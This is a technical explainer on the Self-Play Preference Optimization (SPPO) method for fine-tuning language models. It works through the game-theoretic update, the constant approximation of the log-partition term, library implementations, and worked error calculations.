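# Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO) and Its Constant Log-Partition Approximation

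## Preferences as a two-player game and the exponential-weights update

Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), proposed by Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, fine-tunes a large language model so that people like its responses better. In each round, the model writes several responses to every prompt, and a second, much smaller model compares them in pairs. Training then raises the probability of responses that win more than half of their comparisons and lowers the probability of the rest.

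The rule for how far to move each response's probability comes from game theory. It includes the logarithm of a normalising sum, which varies by prompt and cannot be computed exactly for a language model. SPPO replaces this logarithm with the same constant for every prompt. How much error this introduces depends on the rule, the game it solves and where the sum comes from.

### Scores and their limits

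The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes the stages in which developers usually fine-tune on preferences. They first use supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to imitate example answers. They then gather preference data, where each example contains a prompt, a response that a judge preferred and a response that the judge liked less. From these pairs they train a reward model, which gives a numerical score to any response. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses with high scores, while a penalty keeps it near its starting point. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular alternative, skips the separate reward model and trains on the pairs directly. In reinforcement learning terms, the language model is a policy, and π(y|x) is the probability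 that it gives response y to prompt x.

Reward models, and DPO too, rest on an assumption about how scores turn into choices. In the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, every response y to a prompt x has a score r(y; x), and a judge prefers y to a rival y' with probability

σ(r(y; x) − r(y'; x)),

where σ(z) = e^z / (1 + e^z) is the logistic function. Equal scores give an even chance. A lead of one point gives 73 per cent, a lead of two points 88 per cent.

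Giving each response a single score ranks all responses in one order. If A beats B more than half the time and B beats C more than half the time, then A must score higher than C and beat C more often than it beats B.

Scalar scores cannot represent cyclic preferences. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as in rock, paper, scissors. The scores would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B), r(B) > r(C) and r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) use such a cycle to argue against reward models altogether in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

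*Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann et al., 2015) points out that a population can have cyclic preferences even when each member's preferences are consistent. Three raters are enough to produce a cycle if one ranks responses A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three raters then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry model for these votes gives all three responses the same score, so it predicts an even split on every pair, although the raters divide two to one on each.

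It is less clear how often preferences form cycles among real responses to a single prompt. Wu and colleagues cite Tversky's 1969 observation that people's choices can be cyclic, and a finding by Munos and colleagues (2023) that a model trained to predict comparison outcomes directly was more accurate than one that uses Bradley-Terry scores. The second finding is more relevant to language models, though the higher accuracy need not come from cycles. Learning a reward model can also help when labels are noisy. When Swamy and colleagues randomly flipped some preference labels in simulated control tasks, their method without a reward model matched the reward-model method in some environments and did noticeably worse in others. They attribute this to the averaging that a learned reward model does and their method lacks.

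### The preference game

SPPO works directly with P(y ≻ y' | x), the probability that the judge prefers y to y' as a response to x, without assuming a score-based formula for it. The judge is a preference model that estimates this probability for any pair of responses. The only conditions are that P(y ≻ y' | x) and P(y' ≻ y | x) add up to 1 and that P(y ≻ y | x) = 1/2. The Bradley-Terry model satisfies both, so it is a special case.

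In this setting a response has no quality of its own, only a record against opponents, and the opponent that matters for training is whatever the model currently writes. The win rate of y against a policy π is its average over responses drawn from that policy:

P(y ≻ π | x) = E_{y' ∼ π(·|x)} [ P(y ≻ y' | x) ].

The win rate p(y) = P(y ≻ π_t | x) is the probability that response y to prompt x beats a response drawn from π_t, the policy at the start of iteration t. Averaging p(y) over responses drawn from any policy π gives the probability that π beats π_t. A policy always beats itself with probability exactly 1/2, whatever the preferences, because the two orders of any pair of responses are equally likely and their win probabilities sum to 1. The average of p(y) over responses drawn from π_t is therefore always 1/2.

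In this game, two players each choose a policy, both policies answer the same prompt, and the judge picks a winner. The player who chooses π receives P(π ≻ π'), the probability that π beats the other player's policy π', averaged over prompts. The other player receives 1 − P(π ≻ π'). The payoffs always sum to 1, so this is a constant-sum game.

Dudík and colleagues proposed the von Neumann winner as the thing to aim for in such a game. It is a randomised policy that beats or ties every other policy, so that it wins at least half the time against any opponent:

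π⋆ = argmax_π min_π' P(π ≻ π').

A von Neumann winner always exists, even when no single response beats all others. The proof uses von Neumann's minmax theorem, by which each player in a constant-sum game has a strategy that guarantees the value of the game. Because both players here have the same options and payoffs, that value is 1/2. (Dudík and colleagues count payoffs from −1 to 1, so their value is 0.) If both players adopt π⋆, neither can gain by switching alone, so the pair is a symmetric Nash equilibrium.

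In the cycle of A, B and C, the von Neumann winner gives each response a third of the time. Against A, this mixture ties when it draws A, loses when it draws B and wins when it draws C, for an average win rate of 1/2, counting a tie as half a win. The same holds against B and C. A policy that always answers A loses every time to one that always answers C. If one response beats all the others, the von Neumann winner always gives that response, so when preferences fit a score, the game has the same solution as ordinary reward maximisation.

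### The update, worked by hand

The definition does not include a method for finding the solution. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, described one for a player who faces the same game repeatedly. The player keeps a weight on every option. After each round, the player multiplies each weight by a fixed factor between 0 and 1, raised to the power of the loss that option would have incurred, and then rescales the weights to sum to 1. With a suitable factor, the average of the strategies played can get arbitrarily close to a solution of the game. Wu and colleagues build on the later journal article, *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999).

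For a language model the options are responses, and the loss of a response is its chance of losing to the current policy, 1 − p(y). The rule becomes the exponential-weights update, also known as multiplicative weights or Hedge:

π_{t+1}(y|x) = π_t(y|x) · exp(η p(y)) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y π_t(y|x) · exp(η p(y)).

Rewarding wins and punishing losses give the same update, because the two versions differ only by a factor e^(−η) that all responses share and that dividing by Z(x) removes. Here η is the step size; some papers and code use β = 1/η instead.

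In the same cycle example, the judge always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The current policy gives A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. The win rate of A is 0.5 · ½ for ties with itself, plus 0.3 · 1 for wins over B, plus 0.2 · 0 for losses to C, a total of 0.55. The same calculation gives 0.35 for B and 0.60 for C. With η = 1, the update is as follows.

| Response | π_t(y) | p(y) | exp(p(y)) | π_t(y) · exp(p(y)) | π_{t+1}(y) |
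|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.733 | 0.867 | 0.523 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.35 | 1.419 | 0.426 | 0.257 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.822 | 0.364 | 0.220 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | | Z = 1.657 | 1.000 |

C grows by 10 per cent, the largest proportional gain, because it beats A, the most common response. B shrinks by 14 per cent. A also grows a little, because it beats B and loses to C, and B is still more common than C.

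The step size η determines how much one update changes the policy. With η = 10, the new probabilities are 0.574, 0.047 and 0.379. With η = 100, a single update gives C 98 per cent of the probability and B almost none, even though B beats C every time. The guarantee of convergence to the von Neumann winner therefore applies to the average policy over many rounds with small steps.

Swamy and colleagues independently arrived at the same update in an algorithm they call SPO. They approximated it with standard reinforcement-learning methods on simulated control tasks and left language models to future work. Their payoffs range from −1 to 1, so a step size of η in their formula corresponds to 2η in the one above.

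The update can also be read as a trade-off, and stating it takes one more definition. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution μ lies from another, ν:

KL(μ ‖ ν) = E_{y ∼ μ} [ log( μ(y) / ν(y) ) ].

It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. The order matters, because the average runs over samples from the distribution that stands first. Among all policies π, the updated policy π_{t+1} is the one that maximises

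E_{y ∼ π} [ p(y) ] − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π_t),

the average win rate against the current policy, less a charge for moving away from it. A large η makes movement cheap. To see why π_{t+1} is the maximiser, substitute the update into the expression, which then equals (1/η) · [log Z(x) − KL(π ‖ π_{t+1})]. The last KL term vanishes only at π = π_{t+1}, and what remains, log Z(x)/η, is the best score any policy can reach. In the worked example the new policy wins 0.510 of its comparisons with the old one, the charge is 0.005, and the difference, 0.505, is the logarithm of 1.657.

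Conventional fine-tuning on a reward model has the same objective, except that the reward replaces the win rate and a fixed reference model replaces π_t. Its KL term, KL(π ‖ π_ref), also puts the policy being trained first. The convergence theorem uses KL(π ‖ π_0), where π is an arbitrary comparison policy and π_0 is the starting policy. The error of SPPO's constant takes the form KL(π_t ‖ π_{t+1}), which puts the old policy first and so averages over the old policy's responses, the ones SPPO trains on.

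### The sum over all texts

Physicists call a normalising sum like Z(x) a partition function, so log Z(x) is called the log-partition term. With three responses, Z(x) has only three terms. For a language model, the sum runs over every text the model could write. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and responses of exactly 100 tokens, that is about 10^448 texts, and computing each term requires a win rate that is itself an average over all of them.

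A developer can estimate Z(x) from a limited number of sampled responses, because it equals the average of exp(η p(y)) over responses drawn from π_t. Wu and colleagues calculate that using K responses to estimate the win rates and B more to estimate the average requires on the order of K · B calls to the preference model per prompt.

Taking logarithms of the update separates the awkward term from the rest:

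log [ π_{t+1}(y|x) / π_t(y|x) ] = η p(y) − log Z(x).

The left side is the log-ratio, the amount by which the new policy raises or lowers the log-probability of y. It is easy to compute because the log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, which a language model computes as it reads the text. On the right side, a handful of sampled responses gives an estimate of p(y). The remaining term, log Z(x), depends on the prompt but not on the response.

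Under the exponential-weights update, a response gains probability exactly when its win rate exceeds log Z(x)/η. In the worked example, this threshold is 0.505 at η = 1, so response A, with a win rate of 0.55, gains probability. At η = 100 the threshold is 0.584, and A's probability falls from 50 per cent to under 2 per cent. SPPO uses a squared loss to train the language model to satisfy the update equation, but replaces log Z(x) with η/2, which fixes the threshold at one half for every prompt.

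## The SPPO algorithm step by step

Wu and colleagues write SPPO as a loop. Its inputs are a starting model, a preference model, a step size η and a number K of responses per prompt. Each pass through the loop turns the current policy π_t into the next one, π_{t+1}:

1. Take a set of prompts and sample K responses to each of them from π_t.
2. Use the preference model to estimate, for every pair of responses to the same prompt, the probability that one beats the other.
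3. Average these probabilities into an estimated win rate for each response, and choose which responses to train on.
4. Train a new policy so that the log-ratio of each chosen response comes as close as possible to η times its estimated win rate, minus η/2.
5. Treat the new policy as π_t and start again.

The language model generates all the responses and the preference model evaluates them, so the loop needs no example answers from people or a stronger model. The general algorithm leaves several choices open, including the value of K, the rule for choosing responses and the length of training. Wu and colleagues settled these in experiments with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two openly available models with about seven and eight billion parameters.

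### Sampling and judging

In those experiments, the current policy π_t generated K = 5 responses to each prompt at temperature 1. Temperature sharpens or flattens a model's token probabilities before sampling, and a value of 1 leaves them unchanged. This matters for the theory because the win rate p(y) is an average over responses from π_t, and the log-ratio also compares the new policy with π_t. At a lower temperature, the opponents would come from a narrower policy than the one in the log-ratio, and the regression would no longer match the update it is meant to approximate.

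PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, then judged the responses. It reads the prompt together with two responses and outputs a relative score s(y, y'; x), which is positive when it favours y. The logistic function turns this score into a probability:

P(y ≻ y' | x) = σ(s(y, y'; x)).

The formula resembles the Bradley-Terry model, but PairRM scores each pair separately instead of subtracting one response's score from the other's, so its preferences can form cycles. This makes it a suitable judge for a method meant to handle cyclic preferences. However, these cycles may not match cycles in people's preferences, since a small model's mistakes can also produce them.

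Five responses make ten distinct pairs. A judge of PairRM's size can compare all ten for each of tens of thousands of prompts with modest compute.

### From comparisons to win rates

The estimated win rate of a response is its average result against all K responses to the same prompt, itself included:

p̂(y_i) = (1/K) · Σ_k P(y_i ≻ y_k | x), with P(y_i ≻ y_i | x) = 1/2.

Suppose the five responses fall in a strict order and PairRM is certain about every pair. The best response wins four comparisons and ties with itself, so its estimated win rate p̂ is (4 + 1/2)/5 = 0.9. The other four, from second-best to worst, have estimated win rates of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. SPPO's regression target for each response is η(p̂ − 1/2).

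| Response | Wins | p̂ | Target at η = 1 | Factor on its probability at η = 1 | Target at η = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 4 | 0.9 | +0.4 | 1.49 | +400 |
| Second | 3 | 0.7 | +0.2 | 1.22 | +200 |
| Third | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Fourth | 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.82 | −200 |
| Worst | 0 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.67 | −400 |

The targets in each column add up to zero for any set of comparisons, because the K estimated win rates always average 1/2, as the exact ones do. The targets are closer to zero when the judgements are less confident. If PairRM gave the better response an 80 per cent chance in every pair, the best response would have a win rate of 0.74 and a target of +240 at η = 1000.

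The half point from the self-comparison has a side effect that grows as K shrinks. With K = 2, a response that beats its only rival with probability P has an estimated win rate of (P + 1/2)/2, and its target is

η · [(P + 1/2)/2 − 1/2] = (η/2) · (P − 1/2).

Without the self-comparison the target would be η(P − 1/2), twice as large. A certain winner gets +250 at η = 1000 when the tie counts and +500 when it does not. For general K, let q(y) be the average result of y against the other K − 1 responses. Then

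p̂(y) − 1/2 = ((K − 1)/K) · (q(y) − 1/2).

The other K − 1 responses are independent draws from π_t, so q(y) is an unbiased estimate of the win rate p(y). Including the self-comparison biases the estimate towards one half. In the exact average over π_t, a response is compared with itself only as often as the policy generates the same text, which is almost never unless the response is very short.

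At K = 5 the factor is 4/5, so with η set to 1000 the regression behaves as if η were 800 and the self-comparison were absent. At K = 2 it behaves as if η were 500. Raising η can compensate for this. But changing K while holding η at 1000, as Wu and colleagues did when they compared K = 2 with K = 5, changes both the size of the targets and the accuracy of the win rates.

Four opponents give a rough estimate of a response's win rate. If the true win rate is one half and the judge always returns 0 or 1, the standard deviation is 0.25 for q(y) and 0.2 for p̂(y). At η = 1000, the target's standard deviation is therefore 200, as large as the gap between neighbouring responses in the table above.

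Choosing extreme responses makes the problem worse. Suppose five responses are equally good, but the judge picks each winner at random with full confidence instead of answering 1/2. The ten comparisons can then come out in 1,024 equally likely ways. In 320 of them one response wins all four of its comparisons, in 680 the best record is three wins, and in the remaining 24 every response wins two. The top response therefore averages 3.29 wins and an estimated win rate of 0.76, although its true win rate is 0.5. SPPO would give it a target of about +258 and the bottom response about −258, when both targets should be 0.

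Purely random errors tend to cancel over many prompts. But a judge that consistently breaks ties in favor of longer answers or a certain layout would push the model in one direction. *S-SPPO*, a follow-up method from 2026, addresses a version of this weakness. It reports that the judge will confidently pick an arbitrary winner between two responses that mean the same thing, and it forces a tie in such cases.

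### Choosing two of the five

Algorithms that apply DPO repeatedly to a model's own responses train on one winner and one loser per prompt. For a fair comparison with them, Wu and colleagues also kept two responses out of five and discarded the other three. They ranked the responses by average relative score,

(1/K) · Σ_k s(y_i, y_k; x),

and kept the highest and the lowest. The target for each kept response still comes from its estimated win rate, so PairRM's output enters the algorithm in two forms: raw scores select the responses, and probabilities set their targets.

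Under a Bradley-Terry model, average score and estimated win rate always rank the responses in the same order. With a judge like PairRM they can disagree. Suppose response A loses narrowly to B, C and D, with a relative score of −1 (a 27 per cent chance of winning) against each, but beats E with a score of +7. Let B, C and D tie with one another and beat E by +1 each. A then has the highest average score, 0.8, while B, C and D have 0.4. But the +7 adds just under one win to A's total, so A's estimated win rate is only 0.46. The selection rule would keep A as the winner, but the regression would give it a target of −39 at η = 1000, which lowers its probability. B, C and D, each with a win rate of 0.59, would not be used in training.

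These scores are extreme, and nothing suggests that such prompts are common. But the example shows that in SPPO only the distance of a response's win rate from one half matters, not whether the response is labeled "winner" or "loser".

Discarding the middle responses also loses some information. The second response in the strict ordering has a target of +200, half that of the best, and took as much compute to generate and judge. Training only on the best and worst responses favors those with the clearest judgments, but also those where noise in the win rate is most likely to have exaggerated the target.

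### The regression

Training starts from a copy of π_t, with parameters θ, and minimises

L(θ) = E [ ( log( π_θ(y|x) / π_t(y|x) ) − η (p̂(y) − 1/2) )² ],

where the average runs over the kept responses and their prompts. The subtracted 1/2 comes from SPPO's substitution of η/2 for log Z(x). The policy π_t stays frozen throughout an iteration, so its log-probabilities need computing only once. At each training step the developer computes the log-probability of a kept response under the new policy, subtracts the frozen one, compares the result with the target and adjusts θ to shrink the squared difference.

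At the first step the two policies are identical, so every log-ratio is zero. In the strict-ordering example, the loss on either kept response is then the square of its target, which is 0.16 at η = 1 and 160,000 at η = 1000.

DPO does not constrain individual responses this way. Its loss depends only on the gap between the winner's log-ratio and the loser's, so the winner's probability can fall as long as the loser's falls further. According to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used training library, DPO in practice typically widens the gap by suppressing the less preferred response. SPPO gives each response its own target, which is positive for a winner with a win rate above one half. Wu and colleagues present this as an advantage of SPPO. However, SPPO needs the log-partition term to set each log-ratio separately, whereas the term cancels in a loss that uses only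 the gap between two log-ratios from the same prompt.

At η = 1, the best response should become about one and a half times as likely as before. At η = 1000, a target log-ratio of +400 would multiply the response's probability by roughly 10^174. Because no probability can exceed 1, a response's log-ratio cannot exceed −log π_t(y|x). For example, if the old policy gave a 400-token response an average log-probability of −0.5 per token, its total log-probability is −200. Its log-ratio can then reach at most +200, half the target, and only if the new policy generates that response with probability 1.

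No policy can meet such a target, and one that came close on many prompts would have memorised single answers. At this setting, the target mainly acts as a strong push, proportional to how far the response's win rate is from one half. How far the model moves depends on the optimiser, the learning rate and when training stops.

### The settings in the experiments

Wu and colleagues took only the prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of about 60,000 prompts with responses from various models. To avoid overfitting, they split the prompts into three portions and used a different one in each iteration.

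| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Iterations | 3 |
| Prompts per iteration | about 20,000 |
| Responses per prompt | 5 sampled, 2 kept |
| Preference model | PairRM, 0.4 billion parameters |
| Step size η | 1000 |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Batch size | 64 |
| Criterion for choosing hyperparameters | average win rate on held-out UltraFeedback prompts, with PairRM as judge |

One iteration involved about 100,000 generated responses and 200,000 distinct comparisons, and the regression used 40,000 of those responses. Wu and colleagues carried forward the model after one epoch on that iteration's portion of the prompts, which took a little over 300 parameter updates with 64 prompts per batch.

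The step size η and the learning rate both affect how far the policy moves. The step size sets the target of the exponential-weights update, which a perfectly trained policy would reach, while the learning rate controls how much each gradient step changes the parameters. An η of 1000 would be far too large if training ran until the policy met its targets. With a small learning rate and a few hundred updates, the policy stays much closer to π_t than the targets imply, so η means much less than it does in the theory.

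In the second iteration, the responses come from the policy that the first iteration produced, and PairRM compares them with one another. A response that won 90 per cent of its comparisons in the first iteration might win half of them in the second, because the other responses have improved. The average win rate is one half in every iteration, so a developer who wants to track progress has to compare models from different iterations on the same prompts.

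Wu and colleagues made such comparisons on held-out prompts with PairRM as the judge, and used the results to choose their hyperparameters. Held-out prompts guard against a model memorising the training prompts, but not against it learning to exploit PairRM's errors, because PairRM also sets the training targets. Checking for this requires other judges, such as the GPT-4 models that score AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench.

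### What the public code puts in place of log Z

Wu and colleagues released their code on 25 June 2024, eight weeks after the paper. Four days later, they added a version of Google's Gemma-2-9B-It trained with SPPO. The repository has separate scripts for the steps of each iteration, which are generating responses, ranking them with PairRM and training. The training code builds on the Alignment Handbook, an open-source codebase for preference fine-tuning.

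The procedure is still demanding for an individual. In *SPPO*, the GitHub user kaykyr described adapting it for two home graphics cards as a "frustrating attempt", in which the generation script produced duplicate data and the training code was not quite finished.

The official SPPO code uses β = 1/η in place of η, so η = 1000 becomes β = 0.001. The regression target becomes (p̂ − 1/2)/β, and the constant that replaces log Z(x) is 1/(2β) = 500.

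Many developers will encounter SPPO through TRL, Hugging Face's library for fine-tuning language models with preference data and reinforcement learning. Its DPO trainer has an "sppo_hard" option, which Hugging Face describes as an approximation that replaces the estimated win rates with hard labels, 1 for the preferred response and 0 for the other. The library defines the reward as β times the log-ratio and sets its target to +1/2 for the preferred response and −1/2 for the other. The targets for the log-ratio are therefore +1/(2β) and −1/(2β). SPPO's formula gives the same targets for win rates of 1 and 0, so the constant approximation is built into the option.

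EasyDeL, a separate library for the JAX framework, makes the arithmetic visible. In the loss function that Zare Chavoshi (2025), in *Source code for easydel.trainers.direct_preference_optimization_trainer._fn*, provides under the same name, let a be the log-ratio of the preferred response and b that of the other. The loss on a pair is

(a − 0.5/β)² + (b + 0.5/β)².

Only the two log-ratios in this expression depend on the prompt. The target for the preferred response is 1/β − 1/(2β), where 1/β is η times a win rate of 1 and 1/(2β) is the constant that replaces log Z(x). For the other response, the win rate is 0, so the target is −1/(2β).

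Hard labels remove differences in confidence, so a response that PairRM favours with probability 0.51 gets the same target as one that wins every comparison. They also drop the self-comparison. The table gives the targets for the most extreme case, in which the winner is certain to beat every rival and the loser is certain to lose to all of them.

| Version | Win rates of winner and loser | Targets | Targets at β = 0.001 |
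|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, K = 5 | 0.9 and 0.1 | ±0.4/β | ±400 |
| SPPO, K = 2 | 0.75 and 0.25 | ±0.25/β | ±250 |
| Hard labels in TRL and EasyDeL | 1 and 0 | ±0.5/β | ±500 |

The libraries' users are likely to start from a much larger β. Zare Chavoshi's training function defaults to 0.1, and the sample configuration in *dpo trainer*, a copy of the TRL documentation, uses the same value. This β corresponds to η = 10 and targets of ±5. Over a 400-token response, a log-ratio of 5 raises the average token's probability by just over 1 per cent, which a model can reach without memorising anything. A developer who selects "sppo_hard" and keeps the default β therefore trains on targets a hundred times smaller than with Wu and colleagues' step size.

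A second difference is that TRL's DPO trainer uses a fixed set of preference pairs and does not sample responses or call a preference model. Its reference model is, by default, the model as it stood before training. To run SPPO with it, a developer has to generate and judge new responses between iterations and restart the trainer from the latest model each time. A developer who applies the option once to an existing dataset of other models' responses uses SPPO's loss without its self-play. The label then records which of two outside responses a judge preferred, instead of estimating how often a response beats the policy in training.

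The reinforcement-learning library verl has a community version of SPPO. verl's *Recipe* reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems, rose from 46.6 to 65.6 after 20 epochs of training. Both scores come from verl's own evaluation code, which may not match the official method for that model. The gain suggests that SPPO-style training can work outside the chat setting in which Wu and colleagues introduced it. It doesn't show whether the constant approximation works, because verl's documentation gives neither the loss formula nor the quantity that replaces log Z(x), and doesn't compare the result with any alternative.

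## Why the log-partition term was replaced by η/2

The constant in the TRL and EasyDeL loss functions comes from an appendix to the SPPO paper. Wu and colleagues take K responses to one prompt and derive the limit of log Z(x) as K goes to infinity, for two extreme kinds of preference. In the "disordered" case, a fair coin decides every pair of responses, and the limit is η/2. In the "ordered" case, the responses are strictly ranked, the better one always wins, and the limit is log((e^η − 1)/η). They chose the disordered value because people's intransitive and irrational preferences partly motivated SPPO.

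### When a coin decides every pair

In the disordered case, the judge is certain about every pair, but its preferences are random. For each pair, P(y_i ≻ y_j | x) is 1 or 0 with equal chance, and the judge gives the same answer every time it sees that pair. Let c_ij be +1 if y_i beats y_j, −1 if it loses and 0 when i = j, and let X_i be the average of c_ij over all K opponents. The estimated win rate of y_i is then

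p̂(y_i) = 1/2 + X_i/2,

and the estimate of the normalising sum from the K responses is

Ẑ(x) = (1/K) · Σ_i exp(η p̂(y_i)) = e^(η/2) · (1/K) · Σ_i exp(η X_i/2).

Each X_i averages many fair coin flips, so it approaches 0 as K grows, and exp(η X_i/2) approaches 1. Wu and colleagues show that the mean of each term in the sum tends to 1, while the variance of each term and the covariance between terms tend to 0. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity strays far from its mean, the average of the terms converges to 1, so Ẑ(x) → e^(η/2) and log Ẑ(x) → η/2. Any distribution of pairwise probabilities with mean 1/2 gives the same limit, so the judge does not have to be certain.

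In their derivation, Wu and colleagues mistakenly write the win rate as 1/2 + X_i, but their definitions require 1/2 + X_i/2. Under the incorrect formula, a response that beat every rival would have a win rate of almost 3/2. The error appears in both the October 2024 text and the version published at ICLR 2025. It does not affect the limit, because X_i shrinks to 0 either way.

The factor of 1/2 affects how quickly the expression converges. With it, the mean of each term is cosh(η/(2K))^(K−1), where cosh z = (e^z + e^(−z))/2. When η/K is small, the logarithm of this mean is about η²/(8K). The printed formula, which omits the factor, would give η²/(2K), four times as much.

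At η = 1000, the corrected error is about 125,000/K. Reducing it to 1 would take K = 125,000 responses per prompt, but the experiments used five. Even an error of 1 in a log-ratio changes a response's probability by a factor of about 2.7.

With K = 5 and η = 1000, η/K is 200 and the approximation no longer holds, but we can calculate log Ẑ(x) exactly from the earlier count of the 1,024 possible outcomes of ten coin flips. In the 320 outcomes where one response wins all four of its comparisons, log Ẑ(x) is 900 − log 5, or about 898. In the 680 where the best record is three wins, it is about 699, and in the other 24 it is 500. The average is about 757, so the constant η/2 = 500 is too low by about 257.

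The excess arises because each win rate is estimated against only four opponents, and the exponential magnifies the resulting noise. In this case, the constant is therefore correct for the whole population of responses, but it does not normalise the update defined by the five estimated win rates.

### When the responses form a ranking

In the ordered case, the response in position i from the bottom beats i − 1 others and ties with itself, so its win rate is (i − 1/2)/K. As K grows, these win rates fill the interval from 0 to 1 evenly, and the average becomes an integral:

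Z(x) → ∫₀¹ e^(ηu) du = (e^η − 1)/η.

In the ordered case, the log-partition term is 0.541 at η = 1, close to the 0.5 of the disordered case. At η = 1000, the step size in the experiments, it is 993, which Wu and colleagues round to η. This is about twice the disordered value of 500.

With K = 5 responses, a strict ranking gives log Ẑ(x) = 898, and so do almost a third of the outcomes when each comparison is a coin flip. So a developer who saw only log Ẑ(x) often could not tell a strict ranking from pure chance.

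The figure of 898 is also below the limit of 993, partly because small samples tend to miss the rare responses that contribute most to Z(x). *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026), which fits a policy to a regression target with a similar sampled term, shows that an estimate of Z from N samples can be right on average while its logarithm is biased low. When rewards and response lengths are bounded, the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/N, but it is large at η = 1000 and N = 5. If the responses form a strict ranking and their exact win rates are known, the best of five random responses has an average win rate of 5/6, which puts log Ẑ(x) near 832, about 161 too low. Noise in the win rates pushes the estimate the other way, as in the coin-flip case. Replacing the constant with an estimate from five responses would therefore remove one error but introduce two others that only partly cancel.

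If the judge strictly ranked the responses to every prompt, the log-partition term would be the same for every prompt, but it would equal log((e^η − 1)/η), not η/2. Methods that use a response's quantile as its reward rely on the term being constant.

### Whether intransitivity supports the choice

Wu and colleagues conclude that log Z(x) lies between η/2 and η, depending on how disordered the preferences are. They add that tuning the coefficient 1/2 as a hyperparameter might improve performance on a given dataset. Their ablation study varies the number of responses used to estimate the win rate, not this coefficient. They also note that the constant acts as a baseline, a number subtracted from the reward in a policy gradient to reduce variance, and so need not be exact.

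Intransitivity is a weak reason for picking the lower end. The coin-flip case gives η/2 because every response has a win rate of one half, but cyclic preferences don't always make win rates equal. Suppose the policy gives four responses with equal probability. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as before, but all three beat D. The win rates are 0.625 for A, B and C and 0.125 for D. At η = 1000, log Z(x) ≈ 625, well above η/2 = 500, even though the preferences contain a cycle.

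Log Z(x) can also be close to η/2 when the preferences contain no cycle. If a judge's preferences fit a score perfectly but the judge sees little difference between the responses, all the win rates are near one half. How close log Z(x) is to η/2 depends on how widely the win rates spread. Cycles narrow the spread compared with a strict ranking, but so does a less certain judge, or a prompt to which the model always gives much the same answer.

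Using the coin-flip limit to justify a training rule is also odd. In that limit, every win rate is one half and every regression target is zero, so the policy has nothing to learn.

### The average win rate is always one half

A better argument for the constant needs no assumption about what preferences look like and follows from the definitions in a few lines, though Wu and colleagues do not make it. It starts from the fact that p(y) averages 1/2 over responses drawn from π_t, for every prompt and at every iteration. They use this fact in their convergence proof, but not in the appendix on the constant.

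Z(x) is the average of exp(η p(y)) over the same responses, and the logarithm of such an average has a standard expansion in powers of η, whose first coefficient is the mean of p(y) and whose second is half its variance:

log Z(x) = η · E[p] + (η²/2) · Var(p) + (η³/6) · E[(p − 1/2)³] + …

Since E[p] = 1/2, the first term is η/2. The constant is therefore the first-order approximation to log Z(x) for any preferences, cyclic or not. The normalisation error, δ(x) = log Z(x) − η/2, starts with the second term:

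δ(x) ≈ η² Var(p)/2.

The part of the log-partition term that changes from prompt to prompt is small when the likely responses are about equally good, and larger when some are much better than others.

In the worked example with responses A, B and C, the win rates have a variance of 0.01. At η = 1, the formula predicts an error of 0.005, which matches the exact log Z of 0.505, since η/2 is 0.5. At η = 10, it predicts an error of 0.50, but the true error is 0.36. At η = 100, it predicts 50, but the true error is 8.4, so the expansion is useful only for small η.

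No single constant can replace the log-partition term for ordinary reward models, because their scores can average 3 on one prompt and −2 on another, which changes the first-order term η · E[r]. Win rates avoid this problem only when the opponents come from π_t itself. If the opponents came from a stronger model that beat π_t 70 per cent of the time on some prompt, π_t's average win rate there would be 0.3 and the first-order term would be 0.3η. This matters when a developer applies SPPO's loss to a fixed dataset of other models' responses, as TRL's "sppo_hard" option permits.

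### How large the error can be

The error δ(x) is never negative. The exponential function is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the average of exp(η p(y)) is at least e^(η/2), the exponential of the average of η p(y). The constant η/2 therefore never exceeds log Z(x), and SPPO's target is too high by δ(x) for every response to the prompt.

No win rate exceeds 1, so Z(x) is at most e^η and δ(x) is at most η/2. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) uses the same kind of bound for a related exponential-weights update, limiting the logarithm of the normaliser to the step size times the largest average payoff. If a tie in SPPO's game counts as 0 instead of 1/2, the largest possible payoff is 1/2 and the logarithm of the normaliser is exactly δ(x), which again gives η/2. Hoeffding's lemma gives a tighter bound when η is below 4. For any quantity p between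 0 and 1 with mean 1/2, the logarithm of the average of exp(η p) exceeds η/2 by at most η²/8.

Both limits ignore a constraint on win rates, which have to come from comparisons among the responses themselves. Take any group of responses with total probability m under π_t. Two independent draws from π_t both fall in this group with probability m², and one of the two wins, so the group collects at least m²/2 in wins from its own matches. In a strict ranking, the weakest responses collect exactly this minimum, because they lose to everything outside the group. No preferences can push the weakest responses lower, and since the overall average is fixed at 1/2, none can spread the win rates more widely. A wider spread around the same mean gives a larger average exponential. The ordered limit is therefore the worst case for any preferences:

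0 ≤ δ(x) ≤ log((e^η − 1)/η) − η/2.

For small η, the upper end is about η²/24, a third of Hoeffding's bound, because evenly spread win rates have a variance of 1/12. The table gives the error for this worst case.

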